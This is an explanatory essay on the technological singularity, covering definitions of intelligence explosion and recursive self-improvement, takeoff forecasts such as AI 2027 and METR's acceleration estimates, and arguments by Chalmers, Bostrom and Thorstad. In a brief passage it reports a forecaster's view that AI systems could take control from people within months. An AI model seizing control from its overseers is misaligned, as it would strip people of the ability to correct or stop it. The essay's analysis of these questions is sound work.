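# The singularity as a near-term event: the evidence for and against a rapid AI takeoff, and what it means for long-term problems

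## What "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for people to foresee what comes next. In most current versions of the idea, the cause is AI systems that become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which then build still better ones, until their abilities far exceed the human level. Writers call this climb in ability an intelligence explosion. A takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI that is far more capable. Researchers disagree about whether automated AI research would produce an explosion, a modest speed-up or a burst that fades. This matters in practice because someone who expects far more capable AI within a few years has a reason to leave slow, hard problems for it to solve.

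### Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and the mathematicians

Most later writers start from a passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician Good (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers often omit when quoting Good. Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, whereas the current term, superintelligence, usually means AI that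 far surpasses the best people at nearly all of them. The passage gives an order of events but no timescale, so the explosion could take a week or a century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the term "singularity" popular. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, and called this event a singularity because, once it arrives, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The term's defining idea is that prediction fails, because people forecast by extrapolating from a world in which people do the inventing, and those forecasts become unreliable once something more intelligent takes over. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, since they could once place fantastic inventions millions of years ahead but now found even the near future unknowable.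 He listed four routes to the singularity: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect.

The word predates Vinge's use of it. He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled John von Neumann talking of "some essential singularity" that accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching. Vinge comments that von Neumann apparently still had normal progress in mind, not superhuman intellect.

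That is close to the meaning the inventor Ray Kurzweil made popular. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. He estimated that the rate doubles every decade, which would fit a century of progress, measured at the starting rate, into about thirty years. He also expected the doubling to speed up, and put the figure at 25 years. The singularity is then the period when progress becomes so fast that the change amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described it as a future period rather than an instant, during which people merge with their machines. Unlike Vinge, he thinks people can already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

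Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, sorted these views into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, 2007). The three are easy to combine only when stated loosely. If technology follows smooth curves, forecasters can extend the curves to predict the future, which the event horizon view rules out. An intelligence explosion doesn't require either of the other two views to be true. It could follow decades of stagnation, and people could in principle see it coming.

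Mathematicians use "singularity" more exactly, for a quantity that grows without limit as it approaches a finite date. Exponential growth does not do this, because a quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is still finite on any date. But if the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, all the doublings fit into two years, and the quantity passes every finite level before the two years are up. In Kurzweil's singularity, as Kurzweil says outright, the growth rates stay finite and only look vertical. The philosopher Toby Ord works with models that do have a mathematical singularity, yet in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity. Such a model must stop fitting by the date of its singularity, but it may fit well for a long time before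 then, much as an exponential describes the early spread of an animal population that later runs out of food.

Economists have added their own thresholds, many of which Tom Cunningham collected in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He quotes William Nordhaus, who puts the singularity at the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. Robin Hanson described a world economy that doubles every week to month. A later paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is the mathematical singularity. Hardly anyone predicts that, but many people predict an intelligence explosion in the common sense of a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems.

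### Recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement", the name for the loop that would drive an intelligence explosion, causes even more confusion. It suggests a program rewriting its own code, and Yudkowsky's early "seed AI", designed to understand and modify itself, was something like that. The loop that AI companies now describe involves a whole organisation. AI agents write code and run experiments, automated tests score the results, people choose what to pursue, and data centres do the computing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that none of this requires one AI to rewrite itself. The process is recursive if the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next.

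In a 2026 note, Whitfill and Cunningham, economists at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found three views of how strong that effect must be for the term to apply. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, reserves it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic require full autonomy. Whitfill and Cunningham stopped using the term in any technical sense.

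In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that "We are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used the term more loosely. Reporting on Anthropic's research agenda, it said the company saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and called this "a process known as recursive self-improvement". The process had therefore begun in Axios' sense of the term, but not in Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) uses a definition between these two, describing models that build the next generation "with little human intervention".

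Lambert's version is about acceleration. *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and friction doesn't erode the gains. Lambert expects friction to prevent this. The result would be "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to their own development but progress looks closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. People who expect a takeoff would disagree with this prediction even if they used Lambert's definitions.

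AI research could become fully autonomous without accelerating, or accelerate while people still direct it. AI might do all of the research while good ideas become harder to find, so that progress slows. Or people might keep choosing the research questions while all the later work gets faster, so that progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues warn against assuming, as some writers do, that full automation is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In their models, diminishing returns or a bottleneck can prevent it. The broad use of "recursive self-improvement", for any contribution by AI to making more capable AI, is therefore safer, because it leaves open how much of the work AI does and how that affects the pace. The claims this use covers differ in strength, and evidence for a weaker one is not evidence for a stronger one. The newsletter Turing Post ranks them from weakest to strongest: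 a model writes a useful training script; its contribution makes the next round of development more effective; this continues without people directing it.

### How a model is made

Which parts of an AI system can be improved depends on how companies build it. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions. In pretraining, a program feeds the network an enormous amount of text and has it predict each next word fragment. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the numbers so that the network would have given the correct fragments a slightly higher probability. The result is called a base model.

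Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next fragment a probability of one half, its loss on that fragment is one bit. If the probability is one quarter, the loss is two bits. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a long text, and lower is better. The measure is appealing because it changes smoothly and takes little computation. But, as Lambert stresses, nobody knows in advance how much a given fall in loss will help the people who use the model.

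Later training makes the base model useful. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that a program or another model can score, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. These steps involve a lot of trial and error, and researchers try new ideas on small models before using them in a large, expensive run. Favaro and Clark divide the work into engineering (writing the code and keeping the training running) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results).

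All of it needs compute, the computing power that chips supply. Compute is used to train models, run finished ones, and carry out experiments. The training run that produces a famous model can be a small part of a developer's total compute. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Lambert repeats a count that only 16,000 of Meta's 400,000 chips trained its model Llama 3. If AI systems replace human researchers, they will occupy chips that could have run experiments.

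A company can get a more capable model by using more compute or by getting more from the compute it has. The second route is called software progress, and it comes from better algorithms, data and training methods. As a simple measure of it, Cunningham and colleagues use the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about two and a half each year. The measure covers only one small, old target, and they note that a full account would also cover what models can do and how the gains vary with scale.

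A common measure of AI ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Favaro and Clark, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours on software tasks. The model may finish tasks of that length much sooner than a person would, but it fails half the time.

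Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* classifies intelligence explosions by what AI has to improve. In a software explosion, AI only has to improve software, and the stock of chips can stay fixed. If that feedback loop is too weak, AI might also have to design better chips, and if that is still too weak, improve the factories that make them. Each added loop is slower, because building a chip factory takes much longer than training a model. The generation time is the time it takes to go from one AI system to the better one it helps produce.

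### When takeoff starts, how fast it goes, how smoothly

"Takeoff" covers a date, a speed and a shape. The date is when AI reaches roughly human ability, the speed is how long it then takes to get far beyond that, and the shape is whether ability rises in small steps or leaps from one system to the next. They matter to different decisions. The date determines how long a problem postponed until takeoff would have to wait, and a problem that can wait five years may not be able to wait forty. The speed determines how much time people have to react once takeoff is under way, and the shape determines how much warning people get from each system about the next one.

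Evidence about one of these is of little use in judging the others. For example, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't settle what such a machine would do.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff in 2018 as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and a fast takeoff as one where that does not happen. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Hanson estimated in 2008 that the world economy doubled about every 15 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would be unprecedented. Christiano's test also measures economic output rather than AI capability, so a company could have AI far beyond human ability while world output had barely changed.

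A takeoff could start early and still be slow. For example, AI might match the best human researchers in 2028, but each further gain might take more effort than the last, and factory capacity might limit the supply of new chips. AI far beyond human ability would then arrive in the late 2040s, after governments, schools and companies had lived for twenty years with systems that improved slightly each year.

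In another scenario that starts in 2028, the software feedback loop is strong. AI researchers find a better training method, the next model uses it to find two more, and the time between model generations shrinks from months to weeks. By the end of 2029, the best systems are far more capable than any person. This takeoff is both early and fast, and it is what most people mean when they say the singularity is near.

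A late, fast takeoff would seem for a long time to be never coming. In one such scenario, models remain excellent assistants for decades but can't choose a good research problem until someone finds the missing idea in 2060. By then the world has an immense stock of chips to run it on, and the takeoff lasts eighteen months. A person who had watched thirty years of failed forecasts would have had good reason not to expect it.

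A takeoff can also be smooth but fast. Suppose a company updates its research AI every week, and each version gets ten per cent more out of the same chips than the one before. No single update would surprise someone who had used the previous version, but after a year the AI would get about 140 times as much out of the same chips.

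## Why some forecasters expect it within years

Forecasters who expect takeoff soon usually estimate when a company could hand its AI research over to AI systems, then separately estimate how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. They base the first estimate on trends in what AI can do, AI companies' plans, the growth of compute, and other forecasters' opinions.

### Extending the trends

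The simplest method is to pick a measure of AI ability that has grown steadily, decide what value would let AI do a research engineer's job, and calculate when the trend will reach it. Suppose METR's time horizon is one working day and the job requires a horizon of one working year. The horizon would then have to double eight times. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thought in April 2026 that it was doubling every four months, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At that rate, eight doublings would take less than three years.

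The weak point is the target time horizon, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated engineering, or whether any finite one does. Kokotajlo had just cut his target from three years to one (for tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time) because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August the AI Futures Project was calling its reliance on time horizons a huge weakness.

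### What the companies plan

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said the company might completely fail to meet them. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI at the level of Nobel prizewinners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to state that prediction precisely enough to test, and put its chance of coming true at about 6 per cent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

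Companies often miss their goals, so these dates are weak evidence. They still count for something, because the companies see unreleased models before anyone else and decide how to use their own compute. The AI Futures Project argues that if nobody at the companies thought AI could take over coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do think so must count slightly in its favor.

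### Why compute growth makes the next few years special

Spending on compute can't keep multiplying. If a company spends a billion dollars on training this year and triples that every year, in ten years it will be spending $59 trillion a year, about half of what the world now produces annually. Part of the recent growth was also a one-off, because reinforcement learning began as such a small part of the cost of training that companies could multiply their spending on it many times for little money. Once it makes up half the cost, doubling it raises the total by half.

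Some forecasters conclude that if a breakthrough is coming, it will probably come before growth in compute slows. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute had a one-in-five chance of producing AI that can do AI research, four years of tenfold annual growth would bring the chance to 59 per cent. If growth then slowed to a tenfold increase every five years, the next decade would add only 15 percentage points.

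The argument doesn't establish that one in five is the right number, and its conclusion depends mostly on that number. It also implies that if the early 2030s pass without automated research, the wait could be very long. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that a takeoff that would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029 would instead run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if training compute and research staff grew more slowly. That slowdown may not be close. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, expected more spending on data centres than he had the previous December.

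### Surveys

Wider groups of forecasters give later dates. According to a table in *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, about 2,000 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033, as of February 2026. Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record in forecasting contests, gives about 28 per cent by 2030. The table lists 2040 as the even-odds date in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, but Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey in 2023, reported 2047.

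The answers in that survey depended heavily on the question. When asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave 2047. When asked about every occupation, they gave 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Most people who build AI have no practice in forecasting it, and no survey here reflects the events of autumn 2026. Individual forecasters had already come to expect faster progress by then. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30 per cent.

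### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known near-term forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about an imaginary company called OpenBrain. It begins in 2025 and continues until the company's AI surpasses people, with one ending in which OpenBrain slows down and another in which it races ahead. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all of its programming, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence.

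Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, explained the reasoning behind that leap in a comment published by Interconnects. Human researchers working without AI might need five years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that could replace them entirely. Because the coder makes research five times as fast, this would take one year, or less if the speed-up grows along the way. A fifth of the company's compute then runs 200,000 copies of the new AI researcher at 40 times human speed, equivalent to eight million workers. *AI 2027* puts the resulting research speed-up at only 25-fold, since experiments still take compute and time. If the coder only doubled the pace of research, getting from the coder to the AI researcher would take two and a half years, and the scenario would run past 2027.

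The AI Futures Project never thought this timetable more likely than not. It chose 2027 because that was its most likely single year for AGI, but it gave AGI an even chance only by a later date. Such a gap is normal when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In early 2026, several newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with the new even-odds dates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the figures for the same milestone, AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all intellectual work. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April.

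| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's even-odds date | Eli Lifland's even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* appears) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Much of the field changed its forecasts in the same way in 2025. Wiblin (2026) describes how OpenAI's first reasoning models led many to expect an early arrival at the start of that year, before opinion reversed in the second half. Lifland, a co-author with a strong forecasting record, moved his dates later after correcting errors in the group's first model and after a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Both men moved their dates earlier again when coding agents improved faster than they had expected over the winter.

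In February 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its scenario's measurable predictions and judged that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that AI would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real projects, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent.

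The research speed-up, on which the rest of the scenario depends, scored only 17 per cent. The newsletter Second Thoughts treated this as a serious failure, but Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was misleading. They had come to think that AI helped less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote the scenario, so the speed-up started lower but rose about as steeply as predicted. That is a fair correction, but starting lower also means the speed-up would reach the predicted levels later.

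By August the AI Futures Project estimated that events overall were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in its scenario. The scenario's clearest miss was a chapter set in mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects into one national effort. The project was grading its own work, but FutureSearch, a more sceptical team, reached a similar verdict. Its forecasters had studied the project's models in 2025 and expected later dates. They found the scenario far-fetched at the time, but a year later they wrote that many of its predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

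### Two models of the date

In December 2025 the group replaced its first model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the feedback between AI and AI research. The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute scaled up to account for better software. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the coding, which speeds up software progress and raises effective compute further. At some point the simulated company reaches the Automated Coder milestone, where it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that, progress depends heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

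The first version used time horizons to determine when AI reached the milestone. In August 2026 the group added two alternatives, company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. It also published a simple version of the speed-up method that anyone can check. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

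If AI makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, the gain must double almost nine times and the date becomes spring 2030. Keeping the twofold speed-up but lengthening the doubling time to ten months gives nearly the same date. A twofold error in the growth rate therefore shifts the date about as much as a 25-fold error in how useful AI is today, and the estimate of the growth rate comes largely from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff.

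All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and the group concedes it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a much simpler model in February 2026, with eight parameters by the count in METR's *Notes*. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median date, across many simulations, for AI to be doing more than 99 per cent of AI research. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. Kwa's assumptions are deliberately conservative, and the result doesn't depend on AI having superhuman research taste. It does depend on compute continuing to grow at current rates,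 which cannot last if the argument about spending is right. The model also gives little chance of a date after 2040, which is a lot of confidence for a forecast based on eight uncertain parameters.

### The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for some 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the world five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

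All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define it as AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Among the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

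That last figure deserves little weight. The model gave the observation a chance of under 4 per cent, so the runs that match it are the model's most extreme ones, and the group could not say with any confidence why the model had been wrong. The observation is also uncertain. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

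Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not all as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and thinks many people were belatedly reacting to things the companies had been reporting for months. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks it is a bad plan either to rely on everything happening in 2027 or to assume that nothing will.

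### What happened to earlier dates

People have predicted the singularity for sixty years, and it hasn't come. Good's date, the end of the twentieth century, has passed. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years away. Kurzweil's 2005 book put human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an "infinity point" in 1985. In his scenario, a community of machines as able as human researchers doubles its speed in four years, then in two, then in one, and so on, reaching infinite speed after eight years. The eight years begin only when such machines exist, so the calculation has not yet been tested.

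Of these, only Good's date has clearly failed. Recent forecasts for human-level AI have moved closer, contrary to the joke that it is always a few decades away. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that the typical expert date moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, although the surveys behind those figures define the goal differently.

### The case against short dates

Nathan Lambert's 2025 critique of *AI 2027* in Interconnects begins with benchmarks. Models score almost nothing on a new test, then nearly solve it within 18 months. Lambert says that companies treat these tests as training goals and pay up to millions of dollars for practice data that looks almost identical. If so, the scores show that AI gets better at whatever its makers work on, rather than that its intelligence is soaring. Part of this argument is supported by a later study listed in METR's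 *Notes*, which found that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automated tests on SWE-bench Verified.

Lambert also doubts that better coding leads to automated research, because researchers explore the data, build up intuitions and take risks on large training runs, and a model trained to raise a score learns none of this. Greenblatt replies that *AI 2027* largely agrees, which is why it allows five years of human work between the superhuman coder and the AI researcher, and why coding alone brings only a fivefold speed-up. Greenblatt would say threefold. They disagree about the size of these numbers, and nobody has measured the step from coder to researcher because no company has yet taken it.

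Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought offer a broader argument for rapid progress. They estimate that the total amount of thinking AI can do grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. They argue that once the AI total rivals the human one, research as a whole must accelerate enormously. Sceptics object that the comparison counts better software and hardware as extra AI researchers but gives human researchers no credit for their own better tools. The trends behind the 25-fold figure also depend on each other, because investors would stop paying for chips if software stopped improving. Defenders answer that training compute has grown about a hundred-million-fold since 2017 without the trend breaking, so there must be a specific reason to expect a break in the next few years. The cost of compute is one such reason. The argument supports faster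 research at some point but does not establish when, and Moorhouse considers AI that beats people at practically every intellectual skill unlikely by 2030.

Several objections that sceptics raised in 2025 are now out of date because of results from 2026. Lambert asked why models that had read nearly everything had made no discoveries, but AI systems have since proved open problems in mathematics. Sceptics read the disappointing launches of GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 as the start of a slowdown, and Lambert suggested that research might be decelerating. However, METR found an acceleration at Anthropic, with the uncertainties already described.

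Other objections still hold. As Lorica points out, much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where Lambert always expected rapid gains. Lambert also notes that companies use most of their compute to serve customers and pursue improvements they already understand, and may be reluctant to give much of it to AI researchers with ideas of their own.

### Do incentives explain the short dates?

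Some critics suspect that people predict a near singularity because they profit from it or want it to be true. Lifland once had a similar view. In 2021 he assumed that people drawn to AI safety tend to be those who already expect AI soon, and his own date was 2060. A year later he concluded that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests, and he moved his date to 2050. He says he moved to earlier dates again in 2024, partly because he was spending a lot of time with people who expected it sooner than he did.

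A critic who alleges bias has to show that forecasts err consistently in one direction. In a 2025 survey of AI forecasters that the AI Futures Project describes, respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year. It reached only 81 per cent, but the same people underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Money is a poor explanation for the AI Futures Project's own forecasts, because it wants the companies to pause. A company raising funds has a clearer motive to promise early success. A fair test of whether that motive biases forecasts would compare many such promises with forecasts by people who have nothing to gain.

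## The argument from machines that design better machines

The near-term forecasts assume that once AI takes over AI research, it will go on to produce AI far beyond people. The reasoning behind that assumption is much older than the forecasts, and it has five premises:

1. AI will match people at AI research.
2. AI that matches people at AI research can make better AI.
3. Each gain in AI's research ability leads to a further gain that is at least proportionate.
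4. Nothing stops the process early.
5. Skill at AI research brings general ability with it.

If all five premises are true, AI ends up far beyond people at nearly all intellectual work. But the premises don't determine how long this takes, so someone can accept the whole argument and still expect a slow takeoff. For example, if each generation of AI is 10 per cent better at research than the last, reaching a hundred times the starting level takes 49 generations. That is about four years if a generation takes a month, and about half a century if it takes a year.

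### What the original argument left out

Good needed only a few sentences because he defined the machine as better than people at everything, so he didn't have to ask whether skill at AI research brings other skills. He left readers to infer that, because people designed the machine, one that is better than them at design can make a machine better than itself, unless no better machine is possible. As Toby Ord points out in Forethought's paper on intelligence explosions, Good also left it implicit that the process can repeat.

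Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because his passage contains nothing like the premise about proportionate gains. If every machine can design a better one, the improvements never end, but they may shrink. If the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the total gain never reaches 22 per cent.

### Extendible methods and proportionate gains

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) added the argument's missing steps. He argued that human-level AI would lead to AI more intelligent than any person, which would in turn lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds unless a "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers was cautious about dates, allowing centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step.

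Whether people can go from human-level AI to more intelligent systems depends on how they built the human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, has a similar limitation, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, since researchers could improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. Companies have improved language models this way so far, although most of the evidence comes from models less able than the best human researchers.

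Chalmers's central assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The argument works even if the thesis holds for just one kind of AI, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If successive AI systems score 10, 100 and 1,000 on some test, each scores ten times as high as the last. On a logarithmic scale the same systems score 1, 2 and 3, so the gains shrink from 100 per cent to 50. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure on which the argument works can be rescaled so that the argument fails. He proposes using only scales that fit people's ordinary sense of what far greater intelligence would be.

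Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing, so Chalmers also restated the argument without assuming that it is. This version needs one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as doing science. The second grows explosively only if it rises with the first, a condition that Good's definition left implicit.

Chalmers thought that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process itself, but that the most likely reason for it to stop was that people or AI systems would choose not to continue. He replied in 2012 to 26 papers about the article and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

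### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for a reading group on the book, points out that the formula is true by definition. Any prediction therefore has to come from claims about the two quantities.

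Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise as human-level AI attracted money and talent, then to rise much faster after "crossover", the point at which the AI contributes most of the effort to improve itself. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. If recalcitrance holds steady while optimisation power grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, the model has a mathematical singularity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

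One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance is weaker now. He thought a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the internet. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* asked why such an AI wouldn't have read most of it already, on the way to human level. Language models have since done this in pretraining.

Bostrom also appealed to Moore's law, the doubling of computing hardware about every two years. He argued that if a system's capability doubles every 18 months while people put in constant effort, each unit of effort achieves more as the system improves, so recalcitrance must be falling. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant, because sustaining Moore's law took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

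The eighteenfold increase in the effort needed to double transistor counts between 1971 and 2014 doesn't show that recalcitrance rose. Bostrom's formula counts effort per unit gained, and a doubling in 2014 added over a million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell. Thorstad's other, stronger objection is that a computer with a million times as many transistors isn't a million times as intelligent. Until someone chooses a unit of intelligence, we can't tell whether recalcitrance has risen or fallen.

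### Whether the growth would last

Thorstad grants that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts the rapid growth that is supposed to follow, because such growth often stops early. World population grew very fast for much of the twentieth century, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. By 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

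Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration is so unusual that people should consider it unlikely until they have very strong evidence for it. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, replies that the world economy has accelerated over the long run, so more acceleration would continue an old pattern. The commenter accepts that this wouldn't establish an explosion in intelligence. But the economic record makes Thorstad's starting point less obvious, because how unusual acceleration looks depends on which history one compares it with.

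Thorstad also expects good ideas to become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking, so AI systems doing research would face the same problem.

The best reply is that, even if all of this is true, progress can still accelerate if the amount of research grows faster than its difficulty, as the same commenter on *Summary* points out. AI makes that possible because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, whereas a new drug doesn't create more chemists. Ord's paper for Forethought describes a model in which ideas keep getting harder to find but research output still approaches a mathematical singularity. Whether that happens depends on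 how quickly returns diminish, which economists have tried to estimate.

Thorstad also cites bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times faster. Mines, power plants and chip factories are hard to speed up, and physical laws set further limits. He is right that one slow step is enough to cap the speed, but a tenfold cap would still fit a decade of AI research into a year. Chalmers also sees little reason to think human brains are near the physical limits of intelligence.

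Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Here too, the size of the gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means about ten-to-one odds whether the players are beginners or masters. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent.

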